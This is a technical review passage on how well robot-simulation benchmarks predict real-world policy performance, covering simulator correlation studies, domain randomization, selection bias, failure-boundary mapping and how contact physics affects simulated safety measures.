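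Li and colleagues then changed parts of the simulator to see which ones affected the ranking. On the can task, less accurate values for the arm's stiffness and damping raised the MMRV from 0.031 to 0.070 in one test and to 0.100 in another. The arm's appearance also affected the results. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours but succeeded in 29.3 percent of episodes with one of the corrected versions. To check this sensitivity on the real robot, they wrapped its arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than that of another policy, RT-1-X.

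Li and colleagues had simplified physical properties such as friction and centre of mass, so they checked how sensitive the results were to errors in them. They also repeated part of the evaluation in Isaac Sim and concluded that their approach doesn't depend on the simulator. However, SAPIEN and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, so the repeat was a limited test of the physics. Repeating it in MuJoCo would have tested a different contact model.

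### Five policies in three simulators and on a real robot

In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared one real robot with three simulated benchmarks: VLA-Arena (which runs on MuJoCo), SIMPLER (on SAPIEN) and REALM (on Isaac Sim). The researchers built or selected matching versions of nine tabletop tasks, including picking up, rotating and opening objects, and tested five vision-language-action models on them.

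Each change to a task altered one of four things: the appearance of the scene (blur, contrast and lighting), the positions of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object that the robot had to handle. Each combination of policy, task and change had 20 episodes in each simulator and 5 real ones, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes.

The table lists the policies from best to worst. A is π0, B is π0-FAST, C is π0.5, D is GR00T N1.6 and E is GR00T N1.7.

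| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | C B A E D | C E A D B | C A B E D | C A B E D |
| SIMPLER | E D C A B | E C D A B | C E D A B | not tested |
| REALM | C E B A D | C E A B D | C E B A D | C E B A D |
| Real robot | E C A D B | C A E B D | C A B E D | C E A D B |

The Spearman rank correlations with the real robot were as follows.

| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object | Average |
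|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 |

On the three kinds of change that all the simulators include, the average Spearman coefficient is 0.70 for REALM, 0.60 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. Each simulator has the highest coefficient on one of the three. For five policies in random order, a single coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.5, so REALM's lead of 0.1 over VLA-Arena, based on three coefficients each, means very little.

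The real ranking is also uncertain because each policy had only about 45 real episodes per kind of change. Under the layout change, REALM's ranking differed from the real one only in the order of π0 and GR00T N1.7. The MMRV of 0.008 implies that these two policies were only about 2 points apart on the real robot, or roughly one episode in 45. One more real success for GR00T N1.7 could have removed the error.

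A developer who only wanted to pick the best policy would have done equally well with REALM or VLA-Arena. Both ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, which was correct for three of them.

REALM's rankings also hardly vary from one kind of change to another. Using its layout ranking for all four kinds of change would have raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.825. This comparison was made after the fact, but it suggests that REALM mostly measured which policies are better in general. Its separate rankings did not show which policy copes best with a particular change.

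The researchers also measured which changes hurt the policies most. For each policy, they gave the least damaging change a score of 0 and the most damaging a score of 1, then averaged the scores over the policies. On the real robot, a new object scored 1.00, a new layout 0.68, new wording 0.24 and a new appearance 0.01. The changes ranked in the same order in REALM, with scores of 1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.00. In VLA-Arena, a new layout was the most damaging change for every policy, so it scored 1.00, and a new object scored 0.30.

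The study concludes that simulators that reproduce these weaknesses also rank policies better. With three simulators, that pattern has a one in six chance of arising at random. The severity of a change also depends on choices such as how far the test moves the objects. The researchers had redesigned REALM's layout test, which originally moved only the surrounding objects, to also move the object the robot had to pick up.

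### Whether simulator fidelity explains the spread

The study attributes the different correlations mainly to how realistic each simulator is overall. Its data can't support a claim about physics engines in particular. The engine alone can't explain the order, because REALM and SIMPLER, with the highest and lowest averages, both use PhysX (though versions and settings may differ), and VLA-Arena, which uses MuJoCo, came between them.

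Rendering and control differ as well. *REALM* (2025) lists realistic visuals, control matched to the real robot and several camera views among its features. SIMPLER pastes simulated objects onto a photograph of the real background. Jain, Zhang and colleagues point out in *POLARIS* that this does not work for a camera that moves with the robot's wrist, and most current policies of this type use one. SIMPLER may have ranked these policies badly for that reason, regardless of how it computes contact.

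The tasks don't match fully either. SIMPLER lacked two rotation tasks and the test with new objects. In that test, the objects differed between VLA-Arena and REALM because each used its own defaults. Where the researchers had to build new tasks, they trained all the policies a little further on demonstrations from the simulator. This kept the comparison between policies fair within each simulator, but it may have helped some simulators more than others.

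The researchers tested one alternative explanation, that the simulators disagreed because they used different objects. For the task on which the simulators matched least, putting a banana in a box, they replaced the banana in REALM with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the order of the five policies stayed the same.

This shows that the ranking on one task in one simulator is stable across objects of similar shape. It doesn't rule out differences in camera position, controller or success check on the other eight tasks, or an effect of objects in the other two simulators. To measure how much the physics matters, researchers would need to keep the images, controller and tasks the same and change only the engine or its parameters.

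### Changing the physics of soft objects

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*. They used Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs that can be viewed from any angle. They combined this with a physics model that represents an object as many small masses joined by springs. To find the stiffness of each spring, they filmed a person handling the object and adjusted the model until its motion matched the video.

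Four types of policy, trained only on real demonstrations, packed a plush sloth into a box, threaded a rope through a clip, and pushed a T-shaped block to a target. Zhang and colleagues tested several checkpoints of each policy, saved at different stages of training. They then removed one part of the simulator at a time. To remove the physics fit, they gave every spring in the toy and the rope the same stiffness, and used the wrong friction for the rigid block. Separately, they left out the step that matches the scan's colours to those of the robot's cameras.

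| Pearson correlation with the real robot | Toy | Rope | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without the physics fit | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| Without colour matching | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Isaac Lab | not possible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The physics fit mattered most for the toy, whose floppy limbs had to end up inside a tight box. For the block, the wrong friction made almost no difference, and the MMRV improved slightly, from 0.108 to 0.100. An error in the physics can therefore spoil the ranking on one task and leave it intact on another. Wrong colours did more harm than wrong physics on both the rope and the block. This doesn't show that colour matters more than physics in general, because the size of each effect depends on how wrong the researchers made that part of the simulation.

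The Isaac Lab results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues could not simulate the toy stably there, and they modelled the rope as a chain of rigid links. The images also looked less realistic than in their own simulator, so the correlation of 0.237 for the rope reflects both the rope model and the images.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two by replaying the commands from real episodes in their simulator, so the simulated images had no effect on the robot's actions.

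| Task | Episodes | Same outcome as in reality | Real success | Replayed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 300 | 79% | 44% | 48% |
| Rope | 405 | 87% | 74% | 75% |
| Block | 192 | 91% | 42% | 33% |

For the rope, the replayed success rate was within about a point of the real one even though 52 of the 405 episodes ended differently, because the 28 false successes and 24 false failures nearly cancelled out. For the block, fewer episodes ended differently, but 17 of the 18 errors were false failures, so the success rate was about 8 points too low. An accurate success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the simulator gets most individual episodes right, or vice versa.

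### Scanned scenes and the source of the remaining error

PolaRiS also uses Gaussian splatting, but for rigid objects and more general policies. A user films a scene for a few minutes, and the software turns the video into an Isaac Sim scene with default contact settings. Jain and colleagues recreated six real scenes and tested five policies in each, with 20 real episodes per policy and scene (600 in total). They ran more than 93,000 simulated episodes, although the main comparison needed only 50 per policy and scene (1,500 in total). They scored progress from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting the object.

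The Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.83. LIBERO was poor at ranking the same policies, even after 4,500 episodes per policy. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 95 percent in LIBERO, while their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good.

PolaRiS scores also correlated at 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a large evaluation on real robots. That figure comes from only four policies, and the simulated tasks cover a small part of what RoboArena tests. Jain and colleagues say that current simulators still handle soft objects and complex contact poorly.

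The preprint *PolaRiS* (2025) reports two tests of whether the images or the motion caused the remaining disagreement. In the first, the π0-FAST policy received real camera images, but the real arm moved to the joint positions that a simulated arm had reached, and performance didn't drop. In the second, the policy received simulated images while the simulated arm copied the real arm's joint positions, and performance dropped by about 25 percent across three tasks.

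Jain and colleagues conclude that the images are the main source of error. Their experiment only partly supports this, because neither test isolated the effect of contact. In the test with real images, the robot handled real objects, so the simulator supplied the arm's motion but not the forces between gripper and object. In the test with simulated images, the researchers judged success in the simulator, where the physics engine moved the objects, so some of the 25 percent may come from simulated contact. The experiment does show that the simulated arm moved accurately enough for this policy.

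In another check, they varied friction and mass by up to 20 percent and controller gains by up to 10 percent. All the policies scored lower, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. Moderate errors in these parameters therefore affected the scores more than the policies' ranking.

### How the order can be right when the rates are wrong

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a simulator that ranks policies well but predicts their success rates poorly. The researchers reconstructed three real scenes for two-armed robots and simulated them in MuJoCo. For each of three tasks (moving a cup, putting tape in a box and putting a pen in a box), they trained two policies and compared them in all three scenes. They ran each policy for 20 real and 80 simulated episodes per scene.

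In eight of the nine comparisons, the policy that scored higher in simulation also did better on real robots, but the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31.4 percentage points.

These results are compatible because errors that two policies share cancel when someone compares them. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated rate and $e_i = S_i - R_i$ the error, then

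$$S_i - S_j = (R_i - R_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

A simulator that scores every policy 31 points too low still ranks them all correctly. It reverses the order of two policies only if it raises the worse one's score, relative to the better one's, by more than the real gap between them. In the one comparison that YUBI-Real2Sim got wrong, moving a cup, the two policies had success rates of 40 and 35 percent on real robots and 37.5 and 73.75 percent in simulation. The simulator scored the first policy 2.5 points too low and the second about 39 points too high.

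The false contacts in RoboTwin could likewise change the ranking, because they lowered some policies' scores more than others'.

The figure of eight out of nine needs some caution. In the one incorrect comparison, the policies differed by a single episode on the real robot, 8 successes against 7, so their true order is unknown. One of the correct comparisons, the tape task in one scene, also differed by a single episode in simulation, 15 successes against 14 out of 80. The nine comparisons also involve only three pairs of policies. If the better policy on a task tends to be better in every scene, the evidence is closer to three independent comparisons than nine, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

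The good ranking is also weak evidence that the contact physics was accurate. Nishizawa and colleagues replaced grasping with a rule that attaches an object to the gripper when both fingers touch it, to avoid the slow slipping of MuJoCo's soft contacts. They acknowledge that the rule removes failures caused by slipping.

Small changes to the images did alter the ranking. In the close tape comparison, with the same physics and starting positions, cutting a hole in the reconstructed ceiling changed the two policies' successes from 15 and 14 to 1 and 9. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes from a single forward-facing camera view and left out a random 30 percent of the images, the simulated ranking matched the real one in only six comparisons.

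An error of 31 percentage points shared across policies still makes the simulated failure rate nearly useless for estimating risk. A policy that fails in 10 percent of simulated episodes might fail in 40 percent of real ones, even if the simulator ranks the policies correctly.

### How the choice of policies affects the correlation

A correlation depends on the policies as well as on the simulator. Suppose the simulator's errors are unrelated to how good the policies are and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of $s$, the expected Pearson correlation is roughly

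$$r \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The same simulator, with errors of 10 points, then gives very different results for different sets of policies.

| Standard deviation of the real success rates | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.95 |
| 10 points | 0.71 |
| 5 points | 0.45 |

Adding a very bad policy can therefore raise the correlation. Three of the six policies in Li and colleagues' main comparison were the same model at different stages of training, including one from the very beginning. Zhang and colleagues used 12 to 16 checkpoints per task. Including such checkpoints makes sense for deciding when to stop training, but a high correlation across them doesn't show that the simulator can be used to choose between two finished policies that are a few points apart.

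In the navigation study, the correlation between simulated and real SPL with the improved settings was about 0.87 across all nine agents. It was about zero among the agents that came second to fifth on the real robot, whose real scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.66. With so few agents, noise alone could explain the missing correlation, but a developer with several good agents would have to choose between agents this similar.

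A study can guard against this by reporting the real success rates next to the correlation, or by giving the share of correct pairs separately for large and small real gaps.

### What fine-tuning on simulator data changes

Policies trained on real images often do badly in a simulator because it looks unfamiliar, so Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their policies before testing them in PolaRiS. They collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes and trained each policy for 1,000 more steps on a mix of 90 percent real and 10 percent simulated data. Without this fine-tuning, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies reliably, but too much fine-tuning also lowered the correlation.

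Jain and colleagues did not fine-tune the policies that ran on the real robot, so each point in their comparison pairs the simulated score of one version of a policy with the real score of another. They argue that this is acceptable as long as they derive every simulated version in the same way. The argument is reasonable for ranking, and the results support it for these five policies.

The simulated score then also depends on how well a policy adapts to the simulator. If two policies are equally good on the real robot, one might still learn more from the same 350 demonstrations and rank higher in simulation. In PolaRiS, one policy, PaliGemma, transferred to the simulator less well than the others, which suggests such a difference. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because it started from a model with no earlier training on robot data.

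They describe fine-tuning as a way to get the policies used to the images, and it worked about as well with data from unrelated scenes as with data from the test scenes. But the demonstrations came from the same physics engine, so a policy could also learn from them how firmly simulated objects sit in the gripper. This would hide contact errors that the original policy would have run into.

Fine-tuning also improved REALM's ranking of the policies in the comparison of three simulators. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM reproduced the policies' real weaknesses less accurately than with no fine-tuning, perhaps because the policies had memorized the tasks and responded less to changes in the instruction. Some policies became worse at stacking a cube after fine-tuning, although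 the overall ranking improved.

The researchers could identify ten as the best number only because they had the real results. Someone with new policies and no real trials would have to assume that the same amount of training still works. To test that assumption, a study could choose the amount of training using some policies and measure the correlation on others.

Fine-tuning creates a more basic problem for a safety assessment, because the failure rate is measured on the fine-tuned policy but the robot will run the original. The extra training may have removed some of the original policy's failures and added others.

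## What randomizing the simulator's parameters shows

Domain randomization draws simulator parameters such as friction and mass at random for each episode, whereas fine-tuning adapts a policy to one simulator. Nobody knows the exact friction between a gripper and the next object it will hold, so training with many values is safer than relying on one. Roboticists developed the method for training, where it often works well. Some now also use it to evaluate policies, which requires much more of the random draws.

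### Training and evaluation use the same average differently

Let $\xi$ stand for the list of randomized parameters, $p(\xi)$ for the distribution from which the developer draws them, and $s(\pi,\xi)$ for the success rate of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with those values. The policy's average success rate is the expectation

$$S_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[s(\pi,\xi)\big] = \int s(\pi,\xi)\,p(\xi)\,d\xi$$

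During training, a learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average, usually average reward rather than success rate. To evaluate a policy, the developer keeps it fixed and estimates its average by running many episodes with newly drawn simulator parameters.

The real success rate is also an average, $R(\pi) = \int r(\pi,\xi)\,q(\xi)\,d\xi$. Here $q$ describes how often each condition occurs where the robot will work, and $r$ is the real success rate under that condition. Unless errors cancel, a randomized evaluation predicts $R$ only if $p$ is close to $q$ and $s$ is close to $r$.

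Randomized training can succeed even when the randomization doesn't match what the real robot will encounter. Developers often push the simulated robot at random moments, though nobody will push the real one, because a policy that recovers from pushes also tends to recover from motor and contact errors that the simulator leaves out. Such a policy may work well in reality, but its success rate under random pushes doesn't estimate how often the real robot will succeed. Good transfer after randomized training is therefore evidence that the distribution was useful for learning, but not that an average over it predicts a failure rate.

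### How the range decides the ranking

Suppose policy A succeeds 95 percent of the time when the friction coefficient is at least 0.6 and 20 percent of the time below that, while policy B succeeds 85 percent of the time at any friction. If a share $w$ of the randomly drawn coefficients falls below 0.6, A's average is $95 - 75w$ percent, so B has the higher average when $w$ exceeds about 13 percent.

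| Friction range | Draws below 0.6 | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8, uniform | 0% | 95% | 85% |
| 0.54 to 1.0, uniform | 13% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.4 to 1.0, uniform | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.4 to 1.0, uniform on a logarithmic scale | 44% | 62% | 85% |

None of these ranges is obviously wrong, and neither policy changes from row to row. A benchmark would be more useful if it published A's two success rates separately instead of any of these averages, because readers could then weight the rates by the mix of surfaces they expect.

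As the last two rows show, the ends of a range don't fully specify the distribution. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible case. By default, Isaac Lab draws the friction coefficients for sticking and sliding independently, then lowers the sliding coefficient wherever it exceeds the sticking one. With both ranges set to 0.5 to 1.2, this happens in half of the draws, and the mean sliding coefficient is 0.73. The researchers instead drew the sliding coefficient first and then the sticking one from the values above it, which raises that mean to 0.85. A paper could describe either method as "friction from 0.5 to 1.2".

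The numbers also mean different things in different engines. The coefficient that best reproduced the same cube tosses was 0.10 in Drake and 0.36 in Bullet.

Some training methods adjust the distribution automatically. The survey *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) warns that an algorithm that chooses parameters to maximize simulated reward can do so by making the task easier. One method in the survey avoids this by searching for the distribution whose trained policy performs best on the real robot. Benchmark designers also have an incentive to make the task easier, because narrowing the range from 0.4–1.0 to 0.6–0.8 would add 25 points to policy A's score without improving the policy.

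### Policies that survive in simulation and fall in reality

Jenelten and colleagues' robot is a self-balancing bicycle that can jump and ride down mountain-bike trails. During training, they varied the ground friction, changed the masses by up to 10 percent, shifted the centre of mass by up to 3 cm, and gave the robot random pushes that changed its speed by up to 0.6 metres per second. They also trained a policy without randomization or sensor noise, then compared the policies on simulated trails, with randomization switched off and 4,000 robots at each level of difficulty.

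| Trail difficulty | Survival, trained with randomization | Survival, trained without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 97% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 86% | 94% |
| 4 (hardest) | 78% | 88% |

Jenelten and colleagues call the survival rates in simulation comparable, but the policy trained without randomization failed in 6 percent of runs on average, against 11 percent for the policy trained with it. On the physical robot, policies trained without randomization vibrate strongly and fall at once, so someone choosing by simulated survival would have picked the policy that could not ride at all.

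The experiment doesn't show which part of the randomization mattered. It used one training run per policy, and the paper doesn't report the number of hardware trials. Sensor noise may well have mattered more than friction or mass, because a policy trained only on perfect readings can overreact to small fluctuations in real ones, which would explain the vibration.

Randomized training didn't make the simulated success rate accurate either. On an indoor course with a slalom, a ramp and a staircase, a policy trained with randomization succeeded in 99 percent of simulated runs but only 8 of 10 real ones. If the real rate were also 99 percent, two or more falls in ten runs would occur less than once in 200 such tests. Outdoors, wheel slip ended 20 of the 67 runs that the researchers analysed, even though they had randomized friction over a conservatively chosen range.

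A study of a 12-ton excavator gives stronger evidence that randomization helps transfer. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) trained policies in Isaac Gym to dig obstacles out of soil. They tested the policies on the real machine and in OperaSim, a second simulator with a more accurate soil model. Policies trained with full randomization succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts in both tests. Policies trained with variation only in parameters the researchers considered irrelevant to the task succeeded in less than 20 percent in both. The researchers trained three policies for each condition, so one lucky training run can't explain the gap.

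Varied physics may explain only part of the difference. Full randomization also varied the camera's position, the number of soil heaps over the obstacle, and the obstacle's shape, which consisted of one to eight connected boxes. The study's fixed settings were no covering soil and a single box. If the restricted policies were trained with those settings, they first encountered buried or elongated objects in the tests. Kadokawa and colleagues observed these policies digging repeatedly in the same place, which they attribute to a lack of variety in training.

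The researchers also checked whether their range for the soil was wide enough. The simulated soil consists of cubes about 20 cm across, so nobody can measure the right mass for one of them in a laboratory. The researchers gave the real and simulated excavators the same digging commands and varied the cubes' mass in the simulator. The range of simulated bucket paths covered the real ones. Any benchmark with randomized physics could use a test like this to check that its range includes realistic behaviour, but the test doesn't show how often each value should occur, which an evaluation also needs.

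Randomizing parameters over a small range can matter too. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained simulated quadrotors to balance an inverted pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with mass, inertia and motor response times that they changed by up to 10 percent every ten episodes. The fixed-parameter policy earned a higher reward during training, 428 to 398. On 1,000 new episodes with random parameters, the policy trained on random parameters earned 643 and the fixed-parameter policy 440. These test conditions favoured the policy trained on random parameters, much as each humanoid policy did best in its own training simulator. Haridevan and colleagues didn't compare the two policies on a real quadrotor.

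### Scores on the simulators used for training

Developers can't train on every possible value of $\xi$, so they train on a finite number of draws. The policy that does best on those draws does so partly because it suits those particular values. Muratore and colleagues analyse the resulting error, called the simulation optimization bias, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

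Let $\hat S_n(\pi)$ be a policy's average score on $n$ random simulators, $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest score on them, and $\pi^{*}$ the policy with the highest average over the whole distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat S_n(\hat\pi)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat S_n(\pi^{*})\big] = S_p(\pi^{*})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[S_p(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as every other policy on the simulators used to select it. The equality holds because $\pi^{*}$ doesn't depend on the draw, and the last inequality holds because no policy has a higher overall average than $\pi^{*}$. On average, the training score of $\hat\pi$ therefore overestimates both its own overall average and the best overall average any policy can achieve. The bias is the gap between the first term and $S_p(\pi^{*})$.

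To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a developer draws friction values uniformly from 0.4 to 1.0, measures the exact success rates of policies A and B at those values, and keeps the better policy.

| Friction values drawn | Winner's average score on those values | Winner's average score on fresh values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 83.4% |

Always choosing B would give 85 percent. With a single draw, the developer picks A two-thirds of the time and greatly overestimates its performance. With ten draws, the developer usually picks B, and the error shrinks to two points.

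Muratore and colleagues' training method, SPOTA, uses this analysis to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of random simulators and several reference policies on others, then estimates how far the candidate falls short of them. It resamples the results to compute an upper confidence bound on the shortfall. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, training ends. Otherwise the method starts again with more simulators, for example twice as many.

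An evaluator can avoid the bias more easily by scoring the finished policy on draws not used in training or selection. The bias can be small; when Jiang and colleagues drew new starting states for LIBERO, the scores changed by less than a point. But new draws from the same distribution, in the same engine, can't correct for a poorly chosen distribution or engine.

### Mapping where failure begins

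An evaluator can look for the conditions under which a policy starts to fail instead of reporting one average. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) did this for a scripted controller that picks up and places objects with a simulated Franka arm. The first 10,000 episodes covered eight parameters evenly, including friction from 0.05 to 1.2, mass from 0.05 to 2 kg, object size and errors in the joint angles. Kim then divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins, looked for bins where the success rate was between 30 and 70 percent, and ran another 10,000 episodes within the narrower ranges those bins spanned.

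The same controller's success rate rose from 33.3 percent in the first set of episodes to 63.9 percent in the second because the test conditions changed, as in the friction example.

To draw the boundary, Kim fitted a logistic regression to all 20,000 outcomes. For friction $\mu$ and mass $m$ in kilograms, it gives the probability of success $P$ as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = -1.469 + 3.691\mu - 0.419m - 1.400\mu m$$

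Setting the left side to zero gives the friction at which the controller succeeds half the time:

$$\mu^{*}(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}$$

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs 0.82 (the paper gives 0.62, which doesn't follow from its formula). Above about 1.4 kg, no coefficient in the tested range is enough. Someone who knows which objects a robot will handle can use this boundary without relying on Kim's mix of objects.

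The boundary still depends on how Kim sampled the other six parameters. When the analysis also averages over mass, the success rate crosses 50 percent at a friction of 0.49 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.55). Heavier objects or larger joint errors would move that threshold, and the interval doesn't account for that. The second stage was meant to focus on conditions with 30 to 70 percent success, but only 31 percent of its episodes fell in that range, fewer than the roughly 40 percent Kim expected.

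Kim recommends keeping friction above 0.49 when using a Franka arm for this kind of task. The recommendation is premature, because the threshold comes from a single engine and the study includes no real trials (Kim plans 500). The time step of about 17 ms was also long for simulating contact. The map is more useful for choosing which conditions to test first on the real arm.

The paper also tests a different policy, GR00T N1.6. Kim fine-tuned it on LIBERO, where it succeeded in 97.65 percent of episodes, then ran it in 68 Isaac Sim scenarios, where it failed every time. Kim calls this a cross-simulator gap, but contact physics is an unlikely cause. In all 68 failures, the gripper closed without touching the object, so friction and contact forces had little effect. The images, objects and camera positions also differed between the simulators. The model uses a front and a wrist camera, while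 Kim describes only one camera in the Isaac Sim setup. A scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios, but it presumably didn't need the images, so its success doesn't rule out an error in how Kim connected the model to the simulator.

### When realism or randomization impedes learning

Even in training, wider randomization can hurt performance, because a policy that has to work under every condition may become too cautious to do as well as the real robot could. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that this has led many teams to replace broad randomization with careful measurement of their robots.

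They also argue that an accurate model can make learning harder, especially for large humanoids. During training, the learning algorithm tries random joint targets, and a controller multiplies each error in joint angle by a stiffness to get a torque. The stiffness needed to hold the robot up grows with its mass times its height. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor $c$, its mass and its motors' maximum torque grow as $c^3$, but the required stiffness grows as $c^4$. In a robot twice as large, the same random change in a joint target therefore requires twice the share of the available torque. The motors keep hitting their limits, and the policy learns little from its attempts.

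Morgenstein and colleagues worked around this with the humanoid Apollo. They trained a policy in Isaac Lab with weak joint stiffness and no joint friction, delays or torque limits. At the same time, they trained a network to predict the robot's next pose. A second policy then learned to reproduce those poses in a detailed MuJoCo model that the team had validated against the robot. This second policy ran on the real Apollo without further training. The paper doesn't compare this approach with training directly in the detailed model, so it shows that the approach can work but not how much it helps.

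In the excavator study, a policy trained from the start on buried obstacles with full randomization succeeded only about 20 percent of the time after a week. When Kadokawa and colleagues started with an obstacle on bare ground and added soil in stages, success passed 90 percent within three days. When they gradually widened the randomization without the easier stages, the policy learned faster than with standard training but levelled off far below 90 percent.

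A simulator's unrealistic features can therefore help a policy learn. The Isaac Lab version of Apollo had motors that could not be built, so a high score there would be weak evidence of how the policy would perform on the real robot. Evaluators who reuse a training simulator should check which simplifications its developers made to help the policy learn.

### What no parameter range can include

Drawing a new friction coefficient changes a number in the contact model but not its equations or the solver. If the equations can't produce the real motion with any coefficient, sampling from a wider range won't help. In Drake's later contact model, for example, a box on a slope always creeps. If holding the box still would take half the available friction, doubling the friction coefficient cuts the creep speed by more than half, but no finite coefficient stops the creep. A single-point contact also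 can't resist twisting, whatever the friction value.

When the bicycle robot crossed the ramp too slowly in simulation, its rear wheel hit the edge of the stairs and the robot kept going. On the real robot, the same impact burst tyres and broke rims. The simulated wheel could not break, so varying its friction and mass could not have revealed the danger. Jenelten and colleagues also found that Isaac Sim enforced joint speed limits by adding artificial forces, so they switched the limits off to keep the policy from learning to exploit those forces.

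The mathematical case for randomized training has the same restriction. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) compares the best policy for a random mixture of simulators with the best policy for the real environment. It proves that the performance gap per time step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer, if the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly. The gap shrinks because a policy with memory can identify which simulator it is in and adapt. But the proof assumes that the real environment belongs to the set. If the engine's contact equations are wrong, the real environment is outside the set and the theorem doesn't apply. Short manipulation episodes also leave the policy little time to adapt.

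Developers can widen the set by randomizing the time step, the number of solver iterations and the softness of contacts, as well as the physical parameters. This would reveal some errors that a fixed setting can miss, such as an object that flies out of a container only at certain settings. Training or testing in several engines also varies the contact equations. But if every engine models the wheel as unbreakable, none will predict the burst tyre.

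## Safety measures that depend on the simulator

A simulated safety evaluation records harmful events as well as successes. The simulator can log collisions and how hard they were, dropped or damaged objects, falls, and entries into forbidden space. Some evaluations also test whether the model refuses a dangerous instruction. Errors in contact physics affect some of these measures much more than others.

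| Measure | What the simulator has to get right | Dependence on contact physics |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a dangerous instruction | The image and the wording | Almost none |
| Entry into forbidden space | The robot's path | Low, until something touches the robot or its load |
| Collision, yes or no | The path and the collision shapes | Moderate |
| Neighbouring object moved | Friction and mass as well | Fairly high |
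| Dropped object, or fall of a legged robot | Friction, motor model and solver over many steps | High |
| Peak contact force, and damage computed from it | Contact stiffness and time step | Very high |

This order is an inference from how engines compute contact, and a particular task can change it.

Refusal tests need hardly any physics. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,632 tasks to test whether a model responds correctly to a hazard. The model can carry out the instruction, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed with restrictions, recover by itself or call a person. In *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model is given a still image and an instruction and must judge whether the action is safe. One model, RoboBrain2.0, refused 80 percent of openly harmful instructions but only 20 percent of those with a subtle trap. Changing the physics engine would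 not change these figures. However, the refusal test did not include the eight policies that moved the robot arm in *LIBERO-Safety*, so a reader can't combine the refusal and collision results into a profile of one system.

Any error in the simulated force carries over into a damage score. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes OopsieVerse, a benchmark that converts contact forces, heat and spilled liquid into damage. OopsieVerse gives each object a health score from 0 to 100 and counts a task as safe only if every object stays above 95.

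### Contact time and peak force

Suppose a moving part with a mass of 2 kg hits a fixed surface at 0.5 metres per second and stops without bouncing. The average force depends on the duration of the stop, $\Delta t$:

$$\bar F = \frac{m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t} = \frac{2 \times 0.5}{\Delta t}$$

The average force is 250 newtons if the stop takes 4 ms and 50 newtons if it takes 20 ms. With a limit of 200 newtons, only the 4 ms stop is a violation, although the policy, speed and mass are the same in both cases.

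Simulators use times of this size. In RoboTwin, PhysX separates overlapping bodies within one 4 ms step, while MuJoCo's default time constant is 20 ms. A time constant isn't exactly the duration of an impact, so these forces illustrate the size of the effect but don't predict what each engine would compute.

The peak force is higher than the average. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, the peak is $v\sqrt{mk}$, which gives 393 newtons for the 4 ms stop and 79 newtons for the 20 ms stop. The contact is 25 times stiffer in the 4 ms stop, and the bodies overlap by 1.3 mm, compared with 6.4 mm in the 20 ms stop. Real surfaces also differ in stiffness, so neither value is wrong in general, but a benchmark that uses the same contact setting for a steel rack and a cardboard box can't model both accurately.

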